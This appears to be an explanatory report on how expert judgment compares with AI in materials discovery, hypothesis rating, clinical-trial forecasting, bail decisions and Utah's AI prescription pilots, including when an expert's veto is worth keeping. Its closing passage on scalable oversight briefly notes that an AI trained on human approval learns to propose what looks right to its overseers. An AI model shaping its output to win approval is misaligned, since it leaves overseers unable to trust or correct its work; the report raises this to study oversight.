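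Human experts have still outperformed algorithms in some recent comparisons. Möller and colleagues cite a search for catalysts with 25 adjustable quantities, in which an expert team and a language model each had 160 experiments. The experts tried more varied mixtures and found a catalyst that was more active on average than those from two runs of the model. The model concentrated on a narrow group of mixtures and made reasoning errors that only human inspection caught. But the experts spent 34.7 person-hours on reasoning and the model about one hour, and the model also completed experiments twice as fast. A laboratory with cheap experiments might prefer the model even if it is less accurate.

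A study by Gupta and colleagues, which Möller's team also cites, suggests why a language model might search so narrowly. AI agents did about as well when the researchers shuffled the experimental results they were shown, so they must have been choosing mainly from what they had learned in training rather than from the results. Adding a separate acquisition step to choose the next experiment, as in Bayesian optimisation, recovered the lost performance.

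A language model that relies on the published literature in this way could reproduce the habits that Jia and colleagues found among chemists. A chemist and a model might then both reject an unusual amine because they had learned from the same papers, and their agreement would be poor evidence that the amine would fail.

Published recipes also depend on equipment that another laboratory may not have. *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI* (孙, 2026), a profile of the Duke University researcher Haozhe Wang, describes how his team gave a language model details of their own equipment along with the literature. Students had expected to spend months finding conditions for growing a very thin semiconductor, but the model's settings worked the first time. This is Wang's own account of a success and gives little evidence of how often such advice fails, but it shows that a laboratory can write down some of its private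 information and give it to the system.

### Were the new materials new?

Experts have also disputed automated systems' discoveries. A-Lab, at Berkeley Lab in California, uses computer predictions, recipes from the literature and robots to make inorganic compounds, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) explains. It made 36 target compounds in 17 days, according to *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026). But in 2024 the chemists Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues reviewed the laboratory's reported products and concluded that none was a new material.

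The critics argued in part that the computer predictions ignored disorder. The predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, but in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random. When disorder is taken into account, many of the supposedly new compounds turn out to be known ones. The critics also argued that the software used to interpret the X-ray measurements was not reliable enough to tell the difference. Chemists can state this objection and check it against measurements, so it does not depend on tacit knowledge. It concerns whether the compounds are new and leaves open whether A-Lab is good at making them.

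Google DeepMind's GNoME project drew similar criticism. In 2023 it predicted 2.2 million crystal structures and listed about 380,000 as the most stable. The materials scientists Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri examined the predictions and found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful. Some of this disagreement is about goals, because a compound predicted to be stable isn't necessarily useful. A materials chemist looking for compounds worth making may therefore value the predictions less than a physicist who wants to know everything that could exist.

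### The disavowed study of scientists and AI

MIT says the data cannot be trusted in a 2024 study that seemed to show who should screen AI proposals. The study, posted by an MIT doctoral student, covered more than 1,000 materials researchers at a large company's laboratory. It reported that teams given an AI tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, according to The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*. It also claimed that the best scientists gained most, because they could tell which of the AI's suggestions were promising, while others wasted time testing bad ones.

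In May 2025 MIT disavowed the paper after a confidential review. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the veracity of the research" or in the reliability of its data. The economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, who are named in the paper's acknowledgments, said nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussions.

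Better scientists may still be better at screening AI proposals, but this paper is no evidence that they are. The chip-making game gives some support to a related idea, since algorithms generally did better after taking over from senior engineers. But those engineers supplied data and a place to search, and did not accept or reject the algorithms' suggestions.

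## Can scientists tell which AI hypotheses and which clinical trials will succeed?

The study that MIT disavowed claimed that the best scientists could pick out an AI's promising suggestions. There is little sound evidence on whether they can, partly because a hypothesis is harder to score than a compound or a crystal. A laboratory can often make and test a compound within months, but testing a hypothesis may take years, and the result may support only part of it.

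A hypothesis can also be good in more than one way. It may be true but obvious to everyone in the field, or new but probably false. An improbable hypothesis can still be worth testing because it would matter a lot if true. The risky experiments that Bayesian optimisation sometimes proposes can be worth running for a similar reason.

### Scientists rate AI hypotheses about their own work

In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to judge AI hypotheses about their own research. An AI model extracted the puzzle each paper addressed, along with its background. Then 26 language models proposed hypotheses from this material without seeing the scientists' own. Each scientist received five and rated them for novelty, feasibility, probability of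 being true, and their own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

The scientists' willingness to pursue a hypothesis depended mostly on how probable they thought it was. Each extra point of rated probability was associated with 0.31 more points of willingness, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Scientists also preferred hypotheses that resembled their own, which they rated as more probable and more feasible but less novel. They may have been biased towards familiar ideas, or some of them may have had results that supported a similar hypothesis, since they had already studied the puzzle.

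Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the AI's hypotheses than others who gave the same ratings. They did not rate the hypotheses as less novel, feasible or probable than others did, so they do not seem to have spotted flaws that their colleagues missed. The effect was small. If the researchers measured citation rank from 0 to 1, the gap between the least and most cited scientists affected willingness about as much as a half-point difference in rated probability.

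This reluctance may not be algorithm aversion. Respondents were asked whether they would pursue the idea themselves, and a senior scientist may already have more projects than time. All the respondents knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and none rated similar ideas from human colleagues. Senior scientists might be just as reluctant to take up other people's ideas, much as the national security professionals described earlier gave little weight to any advice.

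### Which rejections could results check?

Bao and colleagues did not test the hypotheses, so their study can't show how often the scientists were right. If a scientist rejects a hypothesis as probably false, a study could test it. If a scientist says the study can't be done, a well-equipped laboratory could try it. A literature search can partly check a claim that an idea is old, though it will miss unpublished failed attempts. But no experiment can show that a scientist was wrong to be uninterested. An earlier study, *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), has the same limit, because it reports how interesting 110 research group leaders found 4,451 AI-generated project ideas.

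Scientists tend to test the hypotheses they like, so the ones they reject are less likely to be tested even when they could be (the "selective labels" problem). A funder could reduce this problem by asking scientists how probable each hypothesis is before asking whether it interests them, and then paying to test a random sample that includes some they rated improbable.

### AI judges rarely reject an idea

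A laboratory with too many hypotheses to read might ask another AI system to screen them. Bao and colleagues gave three AI models from 2025 the same instructions and rating scales that the scientists had used. The models rated nearly every hypothesis a little above the middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. Encouraging the models to give extreme scores barely widened their range.

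The correlation between the models' ratings and the scientists' never exceeded 0.35, so the AI ratings accounted for at most about 12% of the variation in the human ones. If the models had ranked the hypotheses correctly, the laboratory could have taken the top tenth despite the narrow range of scores. The models also rated AI hypotheses as more novel than the authors' own, which no expert ratings in the study support. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave the AI hypotheses an average of 6.67 out of 9 and the authors' 4.36.

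The models also rarely proposed hypotheses that an expected effect would be absent. Human authors predicted this in only 0.8% of papers, and every model predicted it much less often. In 90.6% of the cases where the authors had predicted no effect, none of the models did. A likely reason is the shortage of published negative results described earlier.

Bao and colleagues also trained a model on the scientists' ratings. Given two hypotheses that a biologist had rated differently, the biology version picked the one rated more probable 67% of the time. For comparison, independent conference reviewers agreed on which of two papers was better 61% of the time, although they were judging finished papers rather than hypotheses. Like the Novartis model of chemists' taste, this model was trained to predict what experts prefer, which may differ from what is true.

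### Investigators forecast their own trials

Clinical trials allow a better test of expert judgment. Researchers state a trial's main outcome measure in advance, and if they forecast the result of a trial that is going ahead anyway, even a pessimistic forecast can be checked. The test still leaves out treatments that nobody chose to try.

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, surveyed the lead investigators of newly registered trials. They asked for the probability that the trial would show a statistically significant benefit on its main outcome, recruit enough patients and finish on time. They scored the answers with the Brier score:

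Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The table also shows the score for giving every trial the same probability, based on how often past trials succeeded.

| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Investigators' Brier score | Score using past success rates |
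|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit (104 trials) | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | about 0.25 |
| Enough patients (281 trials) | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Finished on time (536 trials) | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

Investigators would have predicted recruitment and timing more accurately if they had given the average instead of relying on what they knew about their own trial. On the main outcome, they did no better than someone who always said 50%. Their forecasts still ranked successful trials above unsuccessful ones fairly well, with an AUC of 0.76, so they did have useful information.

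The main problem was that the investigators' probabilities were poorly calibrated, which by the researchers' measure accounted for 0.064 of the Brier score of 0.25. A statistician who knew nothing about the trials could therefore have reduced the score to about 0.19 at best by recalibrating the probabilities. Some investigators may also have exaggerated to appear confident, since the survey offered no reward for accuracy. Only 17% of those invited replied.

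Benjamin and colleagues note that cancer experts had shown little skill at predicting trial results in an earlier study. Doussau, Kane and colleagues (2023) reported more encouraging findings in *The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results*. They collected 1,217 forecasts from 148 specialists in breast and blood cancers, covering 25 trials. Brier scores averaged 0.21 to 0.22, and the AUC was 0.70 to 0.73. Half of the specialists had first practised on five completed trials and received feedback on their accuracy, but this training made no significant difference to their forecasting skill.

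Beating 0.25 is a low standard, because if 30% of trials succeed, someone who always forecasts 30% will score 0.21. The AUC is better evidence of skill, because giving every trial the same forecast produces an AUC of 0.5. In *Effect sizes in ongoing randomized controlled critical care trials*, intensive care clinicians' typical forecasts roughly matched their field's low success rate, which was between 5% and 18% in four reviews. That doesn't show that they could tell which trials would succeed.

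### AI forecasts of trial results

A test of AI forecasting is fair only if the model has not already seen the result. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tried to ensure this by searching the web, including news stories and financial reports, for the earliest mention of each trial's results, then testing AI systems on trials with no public results before a cutoff date. The table shows scores on the August 2025 set, which has 857 questions about 240 trials. Each score is the average of a system's accuracy on questions where the answer was yes and its accuracy on those where it was no, so guessing gives 50%.

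| System | Does the treatment beat the comparison? | Does the trial meet its target? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 74% | 58% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74% | 58% |
| Simple neural network | 68% | 68% |
| Random forest, an older statistical method | 62% | 66% |

The language models were better at one type of question and worse at the other. Wang and colleagues did not ask human experts the same questions, so we can't tell from these figures whether AI beats investigators at forecasting trials. Current language models are stronger than the ones in the table.

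It is difficult to tell from a model's scores whether it has memorised answers. On an earlier set of questions, dated January 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80% on whether the trials met their targets, and its training data may have included some of the results. Its score fell to 58% on the later set. Harder questions probably explain most of the drop, because GPT-5, which the researchers did not suspect of having seen the results, also fell from 78% to 58%.

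Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, found more direct evidence of memorization while testing whether language models could predict which of 675 late-stage cancer trials would stop early. Claude Opus 5.5 received each trial's design without its name or registry number, but still gave the correct eight-digit registry number for 69% of them. That number can't be worked out from the design, so the model must have memorized those trials.

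The inputs can also reveal the outcome. When a trial stops early, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who actually enrolled, which in stopped trials was typically 47% of the plan. An unusually small number of patients can therefore help a model predict that a trial stopped early.

With enrolment figures removed, Claude's AUC was 0.90 on the original trials. On 136 other trials, whose final status appeared after GPT-5.5's training data ended, Claude's AUC was 0.72 and GPT-5.5's was 0.65. Claude's training data ran later and could have included the outcomes of about two-thirds of these trials, but its lead over GPT-5.5 was no larger on those than on the rest. Fezzi concludes that memory doesn't explain the difference between the models, though it may explain part of their high scores on the original trials. Scores may also have been lower on the later trials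 because they were harder to predict.

### BrainBench and later tests

A model that has never seen a study can predict its result from patterns in earlier research. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this early on in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, using a test called BrainBench. They took summaries of recent neuroscience papers and wrote a second version of each with a different but plausible result. Neuroscientists picked the real version 63.4% of the time, and language models averaged 81.4%. When the researchers counted only the human answers with the highest self-rated expertise, human accuracy rose to just 66.2%.

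The researchers used each model to calculate how predictable each version was, based on the text the model had learned from, and counted the more predictable version as its choice. A model could therefore succeed by having learned which results usually follow from which methods, without explaining the experiment. Luo and colleagues found no sign that the models had memorised the papers. The models did much worse when given only the sentences that differed, so they were using the rest of the summary. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on reversed text also did well, which suggests that success on BrainBench does not require human-like reasoning.

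Forecasting from patterns is legitimate, and experts do it too. But it tends to fail when a result breaks the pattern, and those may be the results scientists most want to know about. BrainBench was also easier than predicting a result from scratch, because the right answer was one of two options provided.

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) set a harder test with 405 questions about recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry. Some questions were multiple choice, and others required a number or a description of the outcome. Models got 14% to 26% right, and human experts got about 20%. The training data of one model, Claude Opus 4.5, may have included some of the papers on these experiments, which would probably have raised its score.

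The experts were much better than the models at knowing when they could predict an outcome. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought an outcome was unpredictable without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought it was highly predictable. The models were right about 20% of the time regardless of their predictability ratings. An expert who rejects an experiment because its result is already clear may therefore deserve more trust than one who only has a hunch. But this can't apply to many experiments, because the experts averaged 20% overall and so can have rated at most about a fifth of the outcomes as highly predictable.

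On BrainBench, by contrast, the models were more accurate when they were more confident. That study measured confidence by how differently a model responded to the two versions, whereas Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate it. Models may contain useful information about their own reliability that their ratings do not accurately reflect.

Other recent results are mixed. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) found that AI forecasts made from study plans were accurate enough to suggest "substantial scope" for better decisions. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) is less favourable, as its title indicates.

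People and models may do better together, because they find different questions hard. On BrainBench, the correlation between question difficulty for people and for models was only 0.15, compared with 0.75 between models. Agreement from a second model is therefore weaker confirmation than agreement from a reasonably accurate neuroscientist.

### Matching patients to trials

Hospitals can also use AI to find trials for a particular patient. TrialGPT, a system from the US National Institutes of Health, compares a patient's notes with each trial's entry criteria. It can find over 90% of the relevant trials while reducing the list to less than 6% of its original length, according to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*. *From matching to facilitation* reports that TrialGPT matches patients to criteria with 87.3% accuracy, close to that of expert clinicians, and cuts screening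 time by more than 40%.

Accuracy on each criterion can overstate accuracy on whole patients. If a trial has ten criteria and the errors are independent, 87.3% accuracy on each criterion gives about a 26% chance of judging all ten correctly (0.873^10). Real errors tend to cluster, and many would not change the final decision, but staff still have reason to check a match.

No study appears to have reported how often staff reject these matches or why. Staff might notice that the software misread the notes, or know that the patient has become too frail or cannot travel to the hospital. Researchers could immediately check a reported misreading against the patient's records. It would be harder to check a claim that the patient would have dropped out, because the patient never joined the trial.

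Better matching may not increase enrolment much. Fewer than 5% of adult cancer patients join a trial, and this share has barely changed in two decades.

### What experts know about a site, a patient or an assay

Local knowledge should matter most for predicting whether a trial will finish. Of the 434 stopped trials in Fezzi's full dataset, 28% had recruitment problems as a reported reason, and 17% had administration, business or funding. Only 16% stopped because the treatment did not seem to work. A hospital's staff may know that another trial is competing for the same patients or that the research nurse is about to leave, and neither fact is likely to be in a public registry.

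Experts with tacit knowledge don't necessarily forecast well. *Estimating Site Performance (ESP)* reports 56 predictions by trial managers about whether individual sites would recruit enough patients. The managers were right 35 times, but predicting success every time would have been right 34 times. When managers with at least two years' experience predicted success, they were right 75% of the time, compared with 47% for less experienced managers. Most of that gap can be explained without better judgment, because 68% of the experienced managers' sites met their recruitment targets, compared with 44% of the others'.

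Knowing the patients personally did not clearly help therapists make better predictions in another test. *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial* compared therapists with a statistical model at predicting which of the therapists' patients would stop injuring themselves. The therapists were right 63% of the time, and the model was right 67% of the time. Adding the therapists' predictions to the model gave 65% accuracy, so they showed no sign of containing information the model lacked. But the study had only about 130 patients and could have missed a modest contribution.

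Laboratory scientists may have similar private information about an assay, a test that measures a substance or its effect. For example, a biologist might know that one batch of antibodies sticks to the wrong protein and makes a false hypothesis look true. An AI system that reads only the published result cannot allow for this. But the biologist can explain the problem, and other scientists can repeat the test with a different batch.

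## When should an expert's rejection be final?

A biologist who knows that a batch of antibodies is faulty has a good reason to reject a hypothesis that depends on it. But a laboratory cannot investigate every rejection, so it has to decide when to treat an expert's rejection as final. That depends on how well the expert tells good suggestions from bad ones, how many of the AI's suggestions are bad, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

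Suppose an expert rejects 60% of an AI's bad suggestions and 10% of its good ones. If the AI is right 60% of the time, 1,000 suggestions include 400 bad ones and 600 good ones. The expert rejects 240 of the bad and 60 of the good, so 240 of the 300 rejections (80%) are correct. If the AI improves until it is right 95% of the time, only 50 of the 1,000 suggestions are bad, and the expert rejects 30 of them along with 95 good ones. Only 30 of the 125 rejections (24%) are then correct, although the expert is as skilled as before.

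The expert's veto may still be worth keeping. The last column of the table assumes that acting on a bad suggestion does 10 units of harm and losing a good one does 1.

| AI's accuracy | Bad suggestions rejected | Good suggestions rejected | Correct rejections | Net saving from the veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 240 of 400 | 60 of 600 | 80% | 2,400 − 60 = 2,340 |
| 95% | 30 of 50 | 95 of 950 | 24% | 300 − 95 = 205 |
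| 99% | 6 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 6% | 60 − 99 = −39 |

In general, a veto pays when

cost of a bad suggestion / cost of a lost good one > wrong rejections / correct rejections

If the AI is right 95% of the time, the right-hand side is 95/30, or about 3.2. A cost ratio of 10 is well above that, and at that ratio the veto remains worthwhile unless the AI is right more than about 98% of the time.

In drug discovery, rejecting a good recommendation can do more harm than accepting a bad one. A molecule that fails may waste a few weeks of work, while a discarded molecule might have become a drug. If making a bad molecule loses one unit and discarding a good one loses ten, the veto does more harm than good even when the AI is right 60% of the time. The expert rejects 240 bad molecules and 60 good ones, which saves 240 units and loses 600. But if only 10% of the AI's molecules are good, the veto is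 worthwhile again, because the expert rejects 540 bad ones and 10 good ones, which saves 540 units and loses 100.

These calculations assume that the expert's skill stays the same as the AI improves. A better AI's mistakes are probably subtler and harder to catch. If the expert caught only 20% of the bad suggestions from an AI that is right 95% of the time, the veto would save 100 units and lose 95, even if accepting a bad suggestion does ten times as much harm as rejecting a good one.

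### Testing a random sample of rejections

A laboratory's ordinary records don't contain these rates, because of the selective labels problem. The laboratory can estimate them by testing a random sample of the rejected suggestions.

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 molecules and chemists reject 300. The laboratory makes the other 700 and finds that 540 are good. It then draws 30 of the 300 rejected molecules at random, makes those too, and finds that 6 are good. If the same share (20%) holds for all 300, the chemists rejected 60 good molecules and 240 bad ones. Both rates follow:

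good molecules wrongly rejected = 60 / (540 + 60) = 10%  
bad molecules caught = 240 / (240 + 160) = 60%

Finding 6 good molecules in a sample of 30 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 37%, so the chemists may have rejected anywhere from about 30 to 110 good molecules. If losing a good molecule is twice as bad as making a bad one, the veto looks worthwhile at the central estimate, where it saves 240 units and loses 120. At the top of the range, it loses more than it saves, 220 units against 190. Testing 120 rejected molecules and finding the same share of good ones would narrow the range to about 14% to 28%, and the veto would be worthwhile throughout that range.

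Detecting rare successes requires a larger sample. If none of the 30 molecules works, as many as 10% of the rejected molecules could still be good. As a rule of thumb, when n tests find no successes, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n.

The draw has to be random, because chemists who picked the molecules themselves would probably pick the ones they had doubts about rejecting. The people who run the tests should not know which molecules the chemists rejected. A laboratory can select promising rejections more often than others if it records each molecule's chance of selection and corrects for it afterwards.

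Some rejected recommendations should never be randomly selected for testing. A hospital cannot randomly choose patients to receive a drug that their doctors rejected because of a severe allergy, and a laboratory should not make a compound that its chemists rejected as explosive. A randomised trial can be ethical when doctors are unsure which option is better and patients consent. Otherwise, researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as differences between doctors who happen to see similar patients.

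### Using an expert's judgment without a veto

A laboratory can also treat the expert's opinion as evidence and let it count only where it has proved informative. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, propose a way to do this. ExpertTest, which Alur developed earlier with other colleagues, needs pairs of cases with nearly identical inputs, and these are hard to find among X-rays or molecules. The newer method groups cases that the available algorithms cannot tell apart:

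1. Choose the set of models that could realistically do the job.
2. Sort past cases into groups within which no model's predictions have more than a weak relation to the outcome.
3. Within each group, fit an equation that predicts the outcome from the expert's judgment.
4. For a new case, find its group and use that group's equation.

In its simplest form, the equation is

prediction = a + b × expert's judgment

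Each group has its own a and b. If the expert's judgment has no linear relation to the outcome within a group, b is zero and the judgment doesn't affect the prediction there. Alur and colleagues prove that within each group this prediction has a lower average squared error than any model in the chosen set. The improvement is at least four times the squared covariance between the expert's judgment and the outcome, minus a small allowance for any predictive power the models still have within the group.

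They tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays that eight leading algorithms and three radiologists had checked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no more accurate than the algorithms. But in 148 cases all eight algorithms reported a collapse, so their results could not distinguish the patients who had one from those who did not. The published percentages imply that 106 of the 148 had a collapse and 42 did not. The table shows how the radiologists judged these cases.

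| | Correctly cleared, of 42 without a collapse | Missed, of 106 with a collapse |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 0 | 0 |
| Radiologist 1 | 18 | 17 |
| Radiologist 2 | 20 | 29 |
| Radiologist 3 | 8 | 7 |

The radiologists clearly had something to add, but these figures are a poor argument for giving them a veto. A veto by the first radiologist would have prevented 18 false alarms but caused 17 missed collapses, which does more harm than good if a missed collapse is the worse mistake. The radiologists' opinions are more useful as evidence. Before the first radiologist looks, a patient in this group has a 72% chance of a collapse. The chance falls to 49% if the radiologist sees no collapse and rises to 79% if the radiologist sees one. At 49%, a hospital could order another scan instead of sending the patient home.

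The radiologists saw only the X-rays, so their advantage came from skill rather than private information, and a better model might learn that skill. The majority view of five other radiologists served as the correct answer, which may have favoured human readers. In a second test, people looked at photographs of groups who had tried an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had solved it. An algorithm was right 72% of the time, against 67% for the best-performing set of people, but the people's guesses still added information. Here the people did have private information, because the algorithm received only 33 features of each photograph.

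The method needs outcomes for rejected cases as well as accepted ones, so a drug company would have to test some rejected molecules first. It also assumes that predictions don't affect outcomes and that the patterns stay stable. A laboratory that replaces its AI system would have to form the groups again, since the new system may separate cases the old one could not.

### Should only some experts be able to override?

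Experts differ in skill, so a laboratory might give a veto only to those whose past rejections have proved sound. The best evidence on how much experts differ comes from bail judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

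A judge might override the algorithm only because they prefer to release more or fewer people. To control for this preference, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested if the algorithm had released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

The judge had detained some of those defendants, so the researchers had to estimate how they would have behaved if released. Like Rambachan in New York, they did this from the results of lenient judges who saw similar defendants. Without this step, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could have been anything from 0% to 98%, depending on whether one assumes that all the detained defendants would have behaved well or that all would have behaved badly.

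Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and that nearly 70% would have done better by overriding it at random. Overall, the judges' discretion raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points. But the other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

The better judges had about as many years of experience as the others, so seniority would have been a poor way to choose them. They were less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the other judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The other judges also overreacted to unrelated cases. After one of them heard a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime, that judge's release rate for other defendants fell by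 about 12 percentage points, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

Letting only the best 10% of judges override the algorithm would require knowing who they are. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of good judges, but their estimates for individuals were generally too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. The average judge released about 500 defendants, and about 16% of them missed court or were arrested. By a rough calculation, with numbers like these, chance alone can easily move a judge's rate by 3 percentage points in either direction, which is more than the average gap between the judges and the algorithm.

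Few chemists will have 500 tested decisions. Suppose ten chemists are equally skilled and 20% of each one's rejections are mistakes. If the laboratory tests 30 rejections from each, there is a 73% chance that at least one chemist will have three or fewer mistakes, when the expected number is six. The laboratory might then mistake luck for skill and give that chemist a veto. It could guard against this by pulling each person's score towards the group average and checking the apparent best performer on new cases before granting the veto.

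Pressure to perform does not make up for a lack of skill. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges followed an algorithm's advice to detain much more often just before they faced re-election, but rates of missed court dates and new arrests barely changed.

### Recording the reason for a rejection

A laboratory may learn which reasons for rejection are sound more quickly than it learns which experts have sound judgment, because it can pool everyone's rejections. The bail court already kept records of such reasons. In about 10% of cases, court officers noted aggravating factors that the algorithm did not use, usually a perceived threat to the community. Angelova and colleagues found that these factors predicted trouble, but that the weaker judges gave them too little weight. The same judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state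 address, which predicted little.

A chemist could similarly choose a reason for rejecting a molecule from a short list before anyone tests it. The list should include "I can't say why", because people with a sound hunch would otherwise have to invent an explanation. The Novartis fragment study showed that chemists' accounts of their own choices are often wrong, so the recorded reason is a hypothesis to check, not a justification.

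Different reasons also call for different treatment. If the chemist says a competitor holds the patent, somebody can look it up, and the rejection can be final without testing the molecule. Like Meehl's broken leg, such a fact is easy to establish and clearly relevant. If the starting material is contaminated, the rejection should last only until a new batch arrives. If the chemist thinks the molecule will be toxic, or simply dislikes it, the laboratory should include it in the random tests. But thirty tests split evenly among five reasons leave only six for each, so a laboratory will need to combine results from many months.

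### Do people stop paying attention when the AI is good?

An expert who rarely finds mistakes in an AI's suggestions has less reason to check them. Dell'Acqua models this mathematically in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A simplified version assumes that checking a suggestion takes effort worth a fifth of the value of a correct decision, and that anyone who checks gets the answer right. Checking is then worthwhile only if the AI has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. People would therefore check every suggestion from an AI that is right 75% of the time, and make no mistakes. They would never check an AI that is right 85% of the time, so they would make worse decisions with the more accurate AI, getting 15% of them wrong.

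Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and judge which candidates were good at mathematics. The applications described real people who had taken a standard test, so the right answers were known. Recruiters got help from a perfect AI, one that was right 85% of the time, one that was right 75% of the time, or no AI. Those with an AI knew how accurate it was. The table gives approximate results for the 32 applications that counted.

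| AI's accuracy | How often recruiters followed it | Seconds per application | Recruiters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 20 | 72% |
| 75% | 53% | 30 | 75% |
| 85% | 74% | 19 | 74% |
| Perfect | 85% | 19 | 85% |

Recruiters with the weaker AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application, but the evidence that they made better decisions is thin. The difference between 75% and 74% could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.5). Recruiters with the weaker AI did slightly better on a 10-point measure that also took account of confidence, with borderline significance (p ≈ 0.05).

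The experiment gives a stronger reason to doubt the value of the recruiters' overrides. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI were right only about 74% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. Those with the perfect AI had been told that it was almost never wrong, yet overriding it lowered their accuracy by about 15 percentage points. In the model, people who check get the answer right, but recruiters without any AI were right only 72% of the time. An organisation in this position would do better to use the good AI and stop staff from overruling it without strong evidence than to install a worse AI to keep them attentive.

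Attention matters more where a careful expert can catch the AI's mistakes. A laboratory could mix known bad suggestions into the ones its experts review, which would give them something to find and also measure how many they catch. The planted mistakes would need to resemble real ones, or the laboratory would overestimate how many real mistakes its experts catch.

Experts may also lose their skill. In the opinion article *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) argue that young scientists in automated laboratories may never learn how a pipette feels when something is wrong. They recall psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people to handle rare failures but deprives them of the practice they need to do so. They give no measurements of how fast such skills fade. If the skills do fade, an expert veto that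 is worthwhile today may not be in ten years, even if the AI stays the same. A laboratory would have to keep measuring its experts' error rates to notice the change.

### Utah's gradual removal of the doctor's veto

ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a programme that removes the expert's veto in stages. In the pilot, which runs from October 2026 to October 2027, an AI system from Nolla Health can issue first prescriptions for acne to adults. A doctor must approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. In the second stage, which covers 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions without prior approval and a doctor reviews them each day. In the third stage, doctors check a sample each week.

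Only the first stage includes a veto. In the later stages, a doctor can discover a mistake, but the patient may already be using the cream. This risk is easier to accept for acne cream than for most medicines, because the harm from a mistake is usually mild and reversible. The system can choose only from approved treatments, it doesn't handle severe acne, and it can't prescribe pills. Since a bad suggestion does little harm, the break-even rule implies that a veto stops being worthwhile at a lower level of AI accuracy.

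The company reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Agreement is weaker evidence than patients' results, and we can't tell from the agreement rate who was right when they disagreed. The first 100 patients are also too few to rule out rare harm. If doctors find no serious mistakes among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. After 500 patients without one, it could still be as high as about 0.6%. A sensible rule for moving to the next stage would depend on the mistakes found as well as the number of patients treated.

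An earlier Utah pilot deals with riskier drugs. Since January 2026, a system from Doctronic has renewed existing prescriptions for chronic conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. Doctors check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug and a random sample of about 10% after that, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Checking each class separately is a useful safeguard, because a system that handles blood pressure pills well may still make mistakes with insulin.

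In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about the Doctronic pilot, according to *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). The board argued that it was best placed to judge whether a renewal meets the standard of care. The law firm Hooper Lundy reports that the state refused to suspend the pilot. The state replied that the system was "operating safely at the standard of care" and that licensed physicians were overseeing the current phase. The argument about physician oversight will be weaker once doctors check only one renewal in ten.

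## How can people oversee scientific AI that knows more than any expert?

A doctor who checks one AI prescription renewal in ten can usually recognise a bad one. Oversight is much harder when the people checking the AI's work can't understand it. Suppose no chemist understands an AI's proposed method for making a drug. If the chemists accept everything the AI proposes, nobody is checking it. If they reject whatever they don't understand, the company loses the AI's most original ideas, and if it trains the AI on their approval, the AI will learn to propose what looks right to them.

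Research on scalable oversight looks for methods that would let people judge AI work correctly even when the AI is more capable than they are.

### What training on approval can do

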